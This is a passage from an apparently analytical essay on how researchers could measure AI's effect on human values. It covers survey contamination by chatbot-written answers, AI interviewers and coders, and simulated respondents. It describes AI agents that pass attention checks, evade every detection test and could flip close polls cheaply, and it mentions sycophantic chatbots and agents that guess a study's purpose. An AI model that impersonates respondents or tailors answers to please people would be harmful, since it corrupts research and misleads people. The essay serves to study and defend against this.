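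Researchers can test for this by treating each of the other countries in turn as though it were A. If A shows the largest gap among 25 countries, luck alone would produce that result one time in 25. The method works best when the other countries have not had the treatment. The Italian ban met this condition because the rest of the EU kept ChatGPT, but studies of AI in general have hardly any countries without AI to include in the mixture.

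### People and places that AI has not reached

Some other governments have blocked ChatGPT for much longer than a month. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where it was not accessible. These countries would make poor comparisons for Italy or the United States, because a government that blocks a chatbot usually also controls newspapers and schools, and its citizens may hesitate to tell an interviewer what they think.

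Blocking ChatGPT does not stop a population from using AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper described by PPC Land (2026), followed 26,811 secondary pupils for 30 months in China, where ChatGPT is blocked. It found that generative AI raised their homework scores by 18% and lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20%. Comparing Chinese and American pupils would therefore mean comparing users of different assistants in very different societies.

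Comparing speakers of two languages within one country avoids some of these problems, because both groups live under the same government. If chatbots wrote the majority language fluently from 2023 but made constant mistakes in a minority language until 2027, surveys could compare the two groups over those four years. But the minority-language speakers most likely to use a chatbot probably speak the majority language too, and can switch to it. Those who can't may be older or live in remote villages, where values were already changing at a different pace. There is also no clear date on which a chatbot becomes good enough at a language to be worth using.

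Communities that refuse AI, for instance on religious grounds, are likely to be the only groups that stay unexposed for decades. But people who reject chatbots because they value tradition are selected on the same values the researcher wants to measure. The community's average can also change without anyone's values changing. Suppose 900 members rate tradition at 5.0 and 100 rate it at 4.0, for an average of 4.9. If the 100 take up chatbots and leave, the average rises to 5.0. A researcher who surveyed the community before and after might conclude that abstainers had become more traditional and that AI had kept everyone else from doing the same.

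Non-users in the general population are much easier to find, but they differed from users even before chatbots existed. To reduce this problem, researchers can match each user with a non-user who has a similar record. Bonabi and colleagues matched Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones. Before matching, the Italians made 4.0 contributions a week to private projects and the French and Portuguese made 5.2. After matching, both figures were 4.0. Matching works only on recorded traits, so a study of values would need each person's answers to questions about their values from before the users adopted AI.

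A panel can supply those answers. Researchers could take people who began using a chatbot in 2026 and check whether their values had already been changing differently from those of people who still didn't use one. La Ferrara and colleagues made this check for television in Brazil. It would show if someone had been growing more ambitious for years before taking up a chatbot, but it couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from that of a demanding job started in the same month.

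Published panels that record AI use over several years seem to measure performance rather than attitudes. The Chinese study did not measure values, though it followed teenagers, whose values are probably still forming, for much longer than any trial of chatbots and attitudes has lasted. A short questionnaire on values each term would have added little to the cost.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

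All these comparisons get weaker as AI spreads. Take countries A and B again, with the same effect of 0.67 per user and 1,500 people in each survey, and let the number of users grow.

| Users in A | Users in B | AI's true effect on A | Difference between A and B | Margin of error on the effect per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 | ±0.34 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.53 | 0.13 | ±0.51 |
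| 95% | 90% | 0.63 | 0.03 | ±2.0 |

AI's effect on country A grows by more than half, but the observable difference between the countries almost disappears. In the last row, the margin of error is three times the effect. Once everyone in both countries uses AI, the difference is zero no matter what effect AI has had. Formal models of universal exposure describe this problem in more detail.

As adoption spreads, the remaining non-users also become less typical of the population. When half of adults don't use chatbots, many of the non-users are ordinary people who haven't got round to it, but when only 5% don't, most will have a strong reason, such as illness, poverty or a principled objection.

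### Comparing one model with another

Even in a society where everyone has an AI assistant, people will still differ in which one they use. If one assistant favours security and another favours achievement, their users' values should slowly diverge, and researchers can look for that.

Comparing users of different assistants can't detect an effect that the assistants share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, all three chatbots moved people towards personal values by at least 0.31 points, but the largest difference between any two was only 0.12. Comparing the chatbots only with one another would have missed the shared shift. Companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the shared effect could well be larger than the differences. So AI may have changed people's values even if users of different assistants have the same ones.

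People also choose assistants that suit them, and a dated change in one model partly solves this, since users picked the assistant before it changed. The difficulty is time. A company may replace the new version within months, long before it could have a visible effect on values. One way round this is to add up each person's exposure over several years:

exposure = hours with version 1 × leaning of version 1 + hours with version 2 × leaning of version 2 + …

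Researchers would measure each version's leaning by giving it a fixed set of dilemmas. Suppose a positive score means a leaning towards achievement. A woman who spends 100 hours with a version that scores +0.2 and 50 hours with one that scores −0.1 has an exposure of (100 × 0.2) − (50 × 0.1) = 15. A man who spends the same 150 hours with another company's assistant, which scores +0.02 throughout, has an exposure of 3. If AI moves values, hers should have moved further towards achievement than his.

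Researchers could keep personal taste out of the calculation by using the exposure each person would have had if they had stayed with the assistant they used at the start. A change that users did not choose would be even better, such as when a phone maker switches AI companies and replaces the assistant on all its phones. The method would still need years of records on which version each person used, most of which AI companies hold.

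### Keeping a comparison population on purpose

Governments, companies and researchers could also create differences in exposure deliberately. A company might release a new assistant in some regions a few years before others, choosing the order by lottery. Companies have already staggered releases by region, though not by lottery. Europeans waited about four months longer than Americans for Bard and more than a year longer for Claude, but nearly all of them could use ChatGPT in the meantime. A delay is useful for studying values only if it lasts for years and covers every comparable assistant. No company could arrange that alone, because competitors would serve the waiting regions. A government could order it, but Italy's experience suggests that many people would find ways around the order within days.

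Offering access at random is easier. Bocconi University describes an experiment in which students proposed ways to promote the university's merchandise to its alumni. On a scale from 1 to 5, students with access to ChatGPT scored about 0.86 points higher than the control group, whose score was an estimated 2.09, and their proposals were more like those of experts. The experiment covered only one task. In a study lasting several years, nobody could stop the control group from using free chatbots at home.

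A long trial would therefore have to rely on encouraging one group to use chatbots. Suppose a free subscription with some training raises chatbot use in that group from 40% to 60%. If using a chatbot shifts a person's values by 0.10 SD, the two groups will differ by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each group. The trial would also measure the effect only on people whom the offer persuades, and there are fewer of them every year.

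The opposite approach is to pay volunteers to abstain. Researchers could recruit 4,000 adults who are willing to go without chatbots for five years and randomly assign 2,000 of them to do so. Random assignment removes the main objection to studying people who already abstain, which is that their values led them to abstain. Paying each abstainer $50 a month would cost $6 million in total. The trial could detect a difference of about 0.09 SD between the groups if everyone stayed to the end, or 0.125 SD if half of each group left. That would be enough to find influence that builds up year after year. If the effect in Kalla's trial faded, however, it would level off at 0.04 SD, which would be too small to detect.

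Total abstinence from AI is probably impossible, because search results include AI summaries and colleagues write emails with chatbots. A trial of scattered individuals would also miss most of AI's effect on the society around them. The best recruits would be people who have not yet started using AI, since long-term users may still be influenced by it after they stop. Teenagers would be more informative than adults, but they can't fully consent to five years without a tool that their classmates use for schoolwork.

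Abstaining could also harm participants. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, a beginner who gives up ChatGPT produces 15% less, and five years of that could hold back a career. In medicine, random assignment is usually acceptable only while experts are unsure which group will do better. That may no longer be the case for programmers at work, but the exam results from China leave real uncertainty about schoolchildren, so randomly delaying access to AI would be easier to defend in schools than in offices. Volunteers must be free to leave, and those who feel they lose the most by abstaining will leave first.

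Another objection to preserving whole populations without AI is that researchers would be keeping some people behind so that others could learn from them. The burden would tend to fall on communities with little power to refuse. Even if a town voted to keep AI out of its schools, the children and the residents who voted against it would not have agreed. It is hard to see how measurement alone could justify this.

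Recording the differences that arise anyway raises far fewer objections. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in early 2026, and surveying their values now and every year after would provide a baseline for those who start later. Asking a standing panel in many countries the same questions every few months would also provide a baseline for the next unexpected ban or delayed release. Each round would have to record which assistants people use, because an assistant's maker may be the only other source.

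## When AI answers, conducts or analyses the survey

AI can affect a survey's results even in a panel that records everyone's AI use. Respondents can have a chatbot write an answer or let an AI agent fill in the whole form. Survey organisations can use AI to ask the questions, translate them and sort the replies into categories, and some researchers replace the respondents with simulated ones. These are all forms of AI-mediated measurement. If AI is used more, or differently, in one round of a survey than in the last, the results can change even if people's values have not.

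### Respondents who get help from a chatbot

New Instruments' *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a hypothetical store manager in Miami who opens a survey that pays $2.50 after a long shift. He clicks through the first questions, but when one asks him to describe the most important problem facing America, he tells the AI in his browser to answer it and the rest of the survey. He is a real person and eligible for the survey, so an identity check would not flag him.

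Some people admit to milder versions of this. In a survey of about 800 people described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with open-ended questions, and fewer than a tenth said they did so very often. The participants came from Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. The researchers promised that admitting to AI use would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, but some people probably kept quiet anyway. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and people also copy text for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word.

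*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes help that affects only the wording of an answer from help that shapes the answer itself. If a woman writes that her children matter most to her and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the answer still reflects her own priority. If she asks the chatbot what matters most in life and picks something from its list, the chatbot has partly shaped her answer. Researchers receive a fluent paragraph in both cases and can't tell which kind of help she had. The help may also change her mind while she is answering, since Naaman's participants moved towards the position of the AI tool they were writing with.

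Respondents only have to click to answer Schwartz's questionnaire, so they have less reason to ask AI for help. But rating 57 similar portraits in a row is tedious, and an AI agent can do the clicking for them.

### Agents that complete whole surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an AI agent that fills in online questionnaires as an invented person with an age, an income, a home state and other traits. He gave the agent 20 attention checks, questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and simple programs. The agent went through the set 300 times, as a new person each time, and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

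For research on values, the agent's answers matter more than whether it passed. On a scale from 1 to 7 measuring appetite for chaos, the people it invented averaged 1.14 and barely differed from one another. Westwood thinks the model's safety training probably contributed to this. None of the invented people under 30 owned a home, while 94% of those over 65 did. Fake respondents like these would make generations look further apart than they are and distort attempts to separate cohort effects from period effects.

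The answers were also very consistent. On one personality scale, the index of consistency across items was 0.99, compared with 0.57 for the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A rise in this index, which researchers usually welcome, could now mean that more of the answers came from AI.

Westwood also calculated how many false responses it would take to change the result of a close election poll. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 false responses, all for the same candidate, would have changed who was ahead. So few would have been enough because the leads were small, and a lead of two percentage points among 1,600 people is 32 people.

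Nobody inserted false responses into those polls. To do so, an attacker would have needed accounts with the survey companies, and the companies would have had to select those accounts. Westwood thinks polls that sample from lists of addresses are probably immune.

### The dispute over how much contamination there is

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood showed much less than his title suggests. His agent completed a survey when a person gave it the link. To contaminate real research, an agent would have to go undetected in a managed panel, where the company keeps each member's identity, device records and participation history, and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. They also object that Westwood has not released his code, so nobody can check his results.

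One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors published it themselves. Neither fact makes the argument wrong. The distinction between passing one survey and lasting in a panel is good, but it doesn't show how many agents are already in the panels.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific, in which the company's detection tool identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 that people had completed. When the researchers applied the tool to real samples, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 sources, except on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, where it flagged about 16% of 400.

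The flagged responses were also less consistent and showed poorer comprehension than a chatbot's would, so the researchers think they came mostly from old-fashioned scripted bots. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* says in its abstract that differences in quality between human respondents are a much bigger problem than agents.

Even with a perfect score on 125 surveys, a miss rate of 2.4% is hard to rule out, because a tool that misses that share of AI responses has about a 5% chance of catching 125 in a row. The 125 also came from only five AI systems, so the score can't show how well the tool would detect responses from an unfamiliar one. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the study because Prolific has not made the tool available to them.

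Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile published an audit of one platform, with a title that called the contamination "real and substantial". They looked for signs of AI in how fast people typed and whether they pasted text. Rothschild and colleagues reply that the reported rate is probably higher than a researcher would see after routine quality checks, and that the audit omits the questionnaire, the sampling method and the steps of the analysis. They also want researchers to distinguish autonomous agents from people who get help from a chatbot. People using a chatbot may also paste text, so the audit is evidence that real samples contain AI-written text, but not that autonomous agents are taking surveys.

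The audit responded to a letter that shows how easily researchers can raise a false alarm. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) measured the reaction times of 39 people on Prolific and found that several closely resembled computer-generated data. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* objected that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group conceded that its markers were not enough to prove bots were present, but stood by its warning.

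*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful figures because the researchers first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person. Several tests were useless because people often failed them or AI agents passed them. The researchers kept five that nearly everyone passed and agents often failed, then flagged any response that failed at least one.

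| Source of respondents | Number of people | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These figures are higher than those in the Prolific-funded study, partly because people at home can fail the tests by pasting text or looking up an answer. In both studies, MTurk was by far the worst. The difference between Prolific and people tested in person is small enough to be due to chance.

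Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could pass them. The agent was never caught, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. The researchers conclude that nobody could make a living this way, but someone who wanted to influence a result would not need to make a profit. At that price, the 52 responses in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324, not counting the work of getting accounts into the sample.

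People may still produce more bad data than AI does. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman invited the owners of suspicious accounts to video interviews and found people who were often abroad and spoke little English. Litman co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, so he also has a commercial interest in the subject. Bad data from any source causes little trouble for a study of change if its amount and character stay constant. AI is more worrying because the amount and character of the bad data it produces could change a great deal between two rounds of a survey.

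### A rise in a value that nobody's values explain

Let H be the average answer from people, A the average answer from AI and c the share of responses that come from AI. The survey's average is

(1 − c) × H + c × A.

Suppose that people rate a value at 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, both before and after chatbots spread. AI answers average 7.5, and their share rises from 0 to 10%. The second survey gives

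0.9 × 6.0 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 6.15.

The survey shows a rise of 0.15 points, although no human has changed. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, the false rise is 0.06 SD, nearly twice the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion in Kalla's trial.

A larger sample would make researchers more likely to mistake the false rise for a real one. With 1,500 people in each survey, a false rise of 0.06 SD would usually go undetected. With the 13,600 per survey needed to detect Kalla's effect, it would be almost five times its standard error, and researchers would report it with great confidence.

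| What happens between the surveys | People's average | AI average | AI share | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 6.0 | – | 0% | 6.00 |
| AI answers appear | 6.0 | 7.5 | 10% | 6.15 |
| A new model then replaces the old one | 6.0 | 8.0 | 10% | 6.20 |
| People change, but AI answers point the other way | 6.2 | 4.2 | 10% | 6.00 |

In the third row, the share of AI answers stays at 10%, but a new model that favours the value more strongly adds another 0.05 points. The last row shows that contamination can also hide a real change. People's ratings have risen by 0.2 points since the first survey, but the survey's average has not moved.

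AI answers also affect the spread of responses. If they cluster around 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the survey's standard deviation falls from 2.5 to about 2.42. Researchers who expect AI to make people more alike might take this drop as evidence for their theory.

### Why the direction of the error matters

Contamination does the most damage when it shifts answers in the same direction as the influence researchers are looking for. This could easily happen, because the same model may advise people and answer surveys for them. Suppose a popular assistant leans towards achievement, and researchers predict that its users will come to value achievement more. If some users let the assistant fill in the survey, their recorded answers will lean towards achievement whether or not its advice changed anyone's values. An error in the opposite direction would at least make the researchers doubt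 their prediction.

Contamination from chatbot-written answers would also produce most of the patterns that normally strengthen a claim that AI has changed people's values. The trend would begin after chatbots spread, because nobody could have used them to answer surveys earlier. It would appear sooner in countries that adopted chatbots sooner, and it would move towards the values that chatbots tend to express. It might even change on the day a company released a new model.

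Comparing groups would not help either. Suppose the share of AI answers rises to 20% among young people and 2% among old people, and human answers still average 6.0 and AI answers 7.5. The survey would show a rise of 0.30 points among the young and 0.03 among the old, giving a difference-in-differences of 0.27 points, or 0.11 SD, even though neither group's values had changed.

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Removing the flagged responses closed about three-quarters of that gap, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who had not screened the data could have reported that MTurk workers were much more accepting of AI.

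That might be partly true. People who use AI to fill in surveys presumably see less wrong with it, so some of the flagged responses may have reflected the respondents' real opinions. Deleting them would make the sample look more disapproving than it was.

Researchers can still work out how much contamination a result would require. They can give the questionnaire to the most popular models, estimate A, and calculate

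share of AI answers needed = observed rise / (A − H).

If the average score rose by 0.15 points and AI answers average 1.5 points higher than human ones, AI would have to write 10% of the responses to account for the whole rise. If a separate check finds that AI wrote at most 2% of them, those responses account for at most 0.03 points. This estimate holds only if the models answer a researcher as they would answer on behalf of a respondent.

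Experiments are less vulnerable because random assignment should put about the same share of AI agents in each group. If a conversation moves people by 0.40 points and a tenth of the participants are agents that don't react to it, the measured effect shrinks to 0.36. But when Westwood repeated a well-known study of support for military strikes, his agent identified the study's purpose in 85% to 96% of trials. An agent that also gives the answers it predicts the researcher wants would make the effect look larger.

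### AI as the interviewer

Some researchers see AI interviewers as part of the solution. New Instruments suggests that a 15-second spoken answer takes less effort than typing and is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. A voice agent could ask the question and follow up on the reply, as a human interviewer would. This is a proposal, and the long-running values surveys still rely on human interviewers and self-completed forms.

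In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even chatbots instructed not to argue for any value briefly shifted people's priorities. An AI interviewer that talked with people about their lives before asking about their values could cause the same brief shift just as the survey measured those values. If a fifth of the interviews in a new round worked this way and each raised the answers by 0.4 points, the national average would rise by 0.08 points, or about 0.1 SD in that experiment's units. An interviewer that only read out the questions would probably have a smaller effect.

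Human interviewers influence answers too, but their quirks partly cancel out. Suppose each interviewer's manner shifts answers up or down by a typical amount of 0.10 SD. Across 100 interviewers with equal workloads, the average shift is typically

0.10 / √100 = 0.01 SD.

If one AI model with a quirk of the same size conducts all the interviews, the shift remains 0.10 SD. This may not matter within a single survey, because everyone gets the same interviewer. But if the company replaces the model before the next survey, the difference between the two models' quirks will look like a change in the country's values.

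Researchers could measure that difference by randomly assigning some respondents in each round to a human interviewer and the rest to the AI. They would have to keep paying and training human interviewers, which would reduce the savings from using the AI.

### AI as translator and coder

International surveys translate each question into dozens of languages, and small differences in wording can greatly affect the answers. Suppose a country's team once translated "obedience" with a word that also suggests respect for one's parents, and an AI translator later chooses a word used mainly for soldiers and dogs. Fewer parents then say that children should learn it, and obedience appears to be in decline because the survey has lost measurement invariance, meaning that the question no longer measures the same thing each time.

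National translation teams make unrelated mistakes, so the same error rarely appears in several countries at once. If one AI model translates for 40 countries, a tendency to use colder words could affect many of them in the same year, which would look like a worldwide change in values.

AI can also code open-ended answers, which means sorting them into categories that researchers can count. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) gives a fairly careful example. Pew asked 11,114 American adults what they would like politicians to know about their own situation. Two people independently coded 300 of the answers and agreed closely. The researchers then coded another 900 by hand, compared GPT-4o's codes with the human codes for all 1,200, and revised the model's instructions until the two matched 89% of the time.

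One of the categories was "probable AI", for answers that a chatbot appeared to have written. Pew Research Center added this category after people had coded the 1,200 answers, and counted such answers as relevant when it checked the model's accuracy. The 89% therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o can recognise AI writing, which is what researchers would most need to know to track contamination from year to year.

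High accuracy also does not guarantee a trustworthy trend. Suppose that 20% of people mention family in their answers in both 2021 and 2026. In 2021 the coding model finds 90% of these mentions and wrongly sees family in 5% of the other answers. It reports

0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%.

In 2026 a newer model finds 95% of the mentions but wrongly sees family in 10% of the other answers. It reports

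0.95 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 27%.

Family seems to have become more important by five percentage points, or about 0.12 SD, even though nobody has changed and both models were right more than 90% of the time. An ordinary pair of national samples would probably detect a shift of that size.

Researchers can correct the figures if they know each model's error rates from a sample that people have coded:

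true share = (reported share − false alarms) / (mentions found − false alarms).

This gives (22 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 20% for 2021 and (27 − 10)/(95 − 10) = 20% for 2026. Researchers need a new human-coded sample for every round because a model's error rates can change when people write differently, even if the model stays the same. When companies use Claude to rate conversations with Claude, as Anthropic did with its chat logs, any bias shared by the coder and the chatbot is harder to correct.

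### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Some researchers ask a model to answer a survey in place of people, for example as a 50-year-old woman with a degree and a medium income. This is cheap and can help to test a questionnaire. Pew Research Center, which has tried the method but doesn't use it for its reports, warns that such estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement. New Instruments also notes that simulated answers vary too little. They would therefore make a society look more uniform than it is, which is a serious fault when studying whether AI is reducing the variety of people's values.

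To measure the effect of AI, researchers would need simulations to get differences right, which is harder than producing realistic answers. Suppose real people rate a policy at 50 without a message and 53 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 63 is 10 points too high on both answers but gets the 3-point effect exactly right. Another that gives 49 and 55 is within 2 points on both answers but doubles the effect to 6 points.

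*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested how often this matters. It used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three AI models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's beliefs, support for policies and willingness to act.

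The models predicted individual answers almost as well as two simple regressions fitted to real data. Their average errors were 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. When the models estimated the effects of the messages, their errors were 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice those of the regressions. Countries with more realistic simulated answers were barely more likely to have accurate estimates of the effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

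Instructions that made the models' answers more realistic often made their estimates of effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers by similar people, individual errors fell, but errors in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine comparisons. The models also exaggerated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between beliefs and actions was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among one model's simulated people. A simulation of value change could therefore overestimate how many people who come to value nature more will start taking the train.

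The three models were small and already old, so newer ones might do better. But they would have to be much better, because on a scale where answers have an SD of 25 points, an error of 9 points is 0.36 SD, about ten times Kalla's effect. Researchers would also need real experiments to tell whether a newer model had improved, because realistic answers don't prove that it has.

In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how survey answers change over time. They divided World Values Survey respondents in China and the United States into 51 groups by age, sex, education and income, then trained a model to predict each group's most common answer in one wave from its most common answer in the wave before. A second version also used news events from the years between. Predictions improved by up to 31% on questions from the training data and 34% on new ones, compared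 with plain instructions to a model without this training.

Plain instructions are an easy standard to beat. Values change slowly, so a forecaster who repeated each group's last answer might do well. The correct prediction is also only the group's most common answer, which can stay the same even if the share of the group that calls family very important falls from 80% to 60%. The surveys that Pi and colleagues predicted took place in 2017 and 2018, so the models' original training may have included information about the results or later events.

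A better forecaster could still help to estimate the counterfactual. Researchers might train a model only on material from before ChatGPT's release, give it information about the wars and price rises since then, and compare its prediction of what people would value in 2026 without chatbots with real survey answers. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would require a prediction error smaller than that, and nobody could check the prediction against a 2026 without AI. Simulated people could at best stand in for that unobserved society, so researchers would still need to survey real people to learn what actually happened.

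### What protection costs

The most reliable protection against false respondents is to choose people at random and interview them face to face. Pew Research Center points out that when researchers draw names from a list of the whole population, bad actors have no way to volunteer. An interviewer in the room also makes it hard for a respondent to have an AI agent answer for them. A random sample that answers online has only the first protection, and several long-running surveys have been moving to that method.

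Face-to-face interviews are expensive, and people may give more respectable answers to an interviewer than they would online. Suppose one interview costs as much as five web responses. A budget that pays for 7,500 web responses would then pay for 1,500 interviews, and the smallest shift that two such surveys can reliably detect would rise from about 0.05 to 0.10 SD. Web surveys could therefore detect smaller changes, but AI answers alone might produce a false change of 0.06 SD in them.

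A compromise is to use both methods and assign people to them at random. If web answers were always 0.2 points higher than face-to-face answers and are now 0.35 points higher, the extra 0.15 may be contamination. With 1,500 interviews and 7,500 web responses, a survey can reliably detect a gap between the two methods only if it is about 0.08 SD or larger. A change in that gap since an earlier survey of the same size would have to be about 0.11 SD or larger. The comparison would detect severe contamination but would probably miss the case in the worked example.

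Screening is cheaper, but it can discard a large part of the sample. Among 11,114 volunteers in a 2024 Pew Research Center online survey, trap questions would have removed 18%, an automatic screening service 48%, and a requirement to match a voter record 64%. The first two improved the data somewhat, but Pew found that voter matching did not reduce error. Screening can also distort trends if it becomes stricter each year, because a different kind of person may be left in the sample.

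Keeping the questions the same prevents false changes caused by new wording or a new translation. But words change meaning over time, and questions written in 1981 don't cover chatbots. When a question has to change, researchers can give the old version to one random half of the sample and the new version to the other half. This makes the result for each version less precise, increasing its standard error by about 41%.

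Researchers can also freeze the coding model if they use one they can download and store. A model that runs only on a company's servers may disappear when the company retires it. With a frozen model, researchers would have to accept its mistakes long after better models exist. It might also handle new slang badly, in which case its errors would grow over time.

Alternatively, researchers can recode all the old answers with the best current model. If the newer model in the example coded the 2021 answers as well, the result would be 27% for both years and the false rise would disappear. The computing is cheap, but researchers need the original text and permission to reuse it, and many archives hold only the codes. Recoding also cannot correct for a change in whether people or AI wrote the answers, or in which people or AI did.

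All of this depends on knowing where the survey used AI. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) presents a disclosure tool produced by a task force of American pollsters. For a study of change, a survey team would need to record which model it used to ask each question or to translate or code each answer, and on what date. Keeping this record takes little money but a lot of discipline, because someone may need it 20 years later.

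Recorded behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer. A chatbot can answer that family comes first, but it can't have a child or move back to the town where a respondent's parents live. La Ferrara and colleagues used births as a measure that did not depend on what anyone told an interviewer. Linking such records to individuals requires consent and raises privacy concerns. Behaviour is also slow to change, and the reasons for it can be ambiguous, since people may move home because they value family or because the rent is lower. As people let assistants shop, apply for jobs or choose investments for them, some records of behaviour will include AI decisions too.

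None of these measures removes an influence that the respondent has already absorbed. Suppose a woman has consulted a chatbot about her career for two years and now puts achievement further ahead of family than she used to. She will say so even when an interviewer visits her home and asks a question written in 2002 while her phone is in another room. The survey should record her answer because researchers want to measure this kind of change, although they can't tell from it whether the chatbot or a promotion at work was the cause. The case is harder if a man asked his AI assistant on the morning of the interview what he ought to want from life and repeats its reply to the interviewer. Only a second interview some months later could show whether he still holds that view.

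## When everyone is exposed: models of people and AI shaping each other

Someone who repeats an AI assistant's view to an interviewer may also post it online, where an AI company can collect it as training data for its next model. AI then learns from people it has already influenced. Once nearly everyone is exposed, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. Several have therefore built mathematical models of people and AI shaping each other. These models show what would follow from certain assumptions, but they can't show that the assumptions are true.

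### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu and colleagues, who looked for a loss of variety in chat logs, also built a model in which N agents estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. One agent is an AI and the others are people who never talk to each other. In each round, everyone takes a new measurement, with some random error, and averages it with their earlier ones. The people tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI pools their reports and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements.

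In this model, an agent's confidence grows in proportion to its evidence, so ten equally good measurements give ten times the confidence of one. When an agent combines two beliefs, the one held with more confidence counts for more. Let a be the trust the AI places in each person and b the trust each person places in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it.

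The people's only mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source. Suppose Maria measures 14 degrees and reports it to the AI. The AI's announcement already includes her report, but when it comes back close to 14, she takes it as confirmation and becomes more confident. She and everyone else then report their increased confidence to the AI, which becomes more confident too.

The effect depends on how much confidence comes back on each trip around the loop. If every person gains one unit of confidence, the AI gains (N − 1) × a units, and each person takes back b times that amount:

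confidence returned = (N − 1) × a × b.

If the product is below 1, the echo shrinks with each trip, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and everyone converges on the truth. If the product is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. New measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the population settles on a false value.

With N = 101, there are 100 people. If both weights are 0.1, the AI gains 100 × 0.1 = 10 units and each person takes back 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit, which is exactly the threshold.

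| Both trust weights | Returned after one trip | Left after ten trips | Where beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | The truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | The truth, but with too much confidence on the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | A false value |

In this model, people can lock in a false belief even if they ignore almost nine-tenths of the AI's stated confidence. Qiu and colleagues checked the result with simulations, and all 15 runs with a product of 1.1 ended on a false value.

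The false belief may be only slightly wrong, though. It freezes at a value that depends mostly on the early measurements, and the errors of 100 people largely cancel out. By a rough calculation, the frozen belief would typically be off by about a tenth as much as a single measurement. It would be much further off if people's early errors were all in the same direction, as they might be after a misleading news story.

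Even careful people can fall into the double counting. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes it in a conversation between one person and an agreeable chatbot, which picks examples that fit the user's guess. A user who reasons perfectly but believes the examples are a fair sample becomes more confident with each one without learning anything about the world.

### Would the loop run this way in practice?

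Population size matters a great deal in the formula, and this may be its weakest part. If the trust weights stayed fixed as the population grew, a billion users would need weights of only about 0.00003 to lock in a false belief. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust may fall as groups grow, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, so that a = 1/(N − 1). The product is then

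(N − 1) × 1/(N − 1) × b = b,

and beliefs lock in only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many people there are. Qiu and colleagues assume the weights instead of estimating them from data, so the formula can't tell us which side of the threshold a real society is on.

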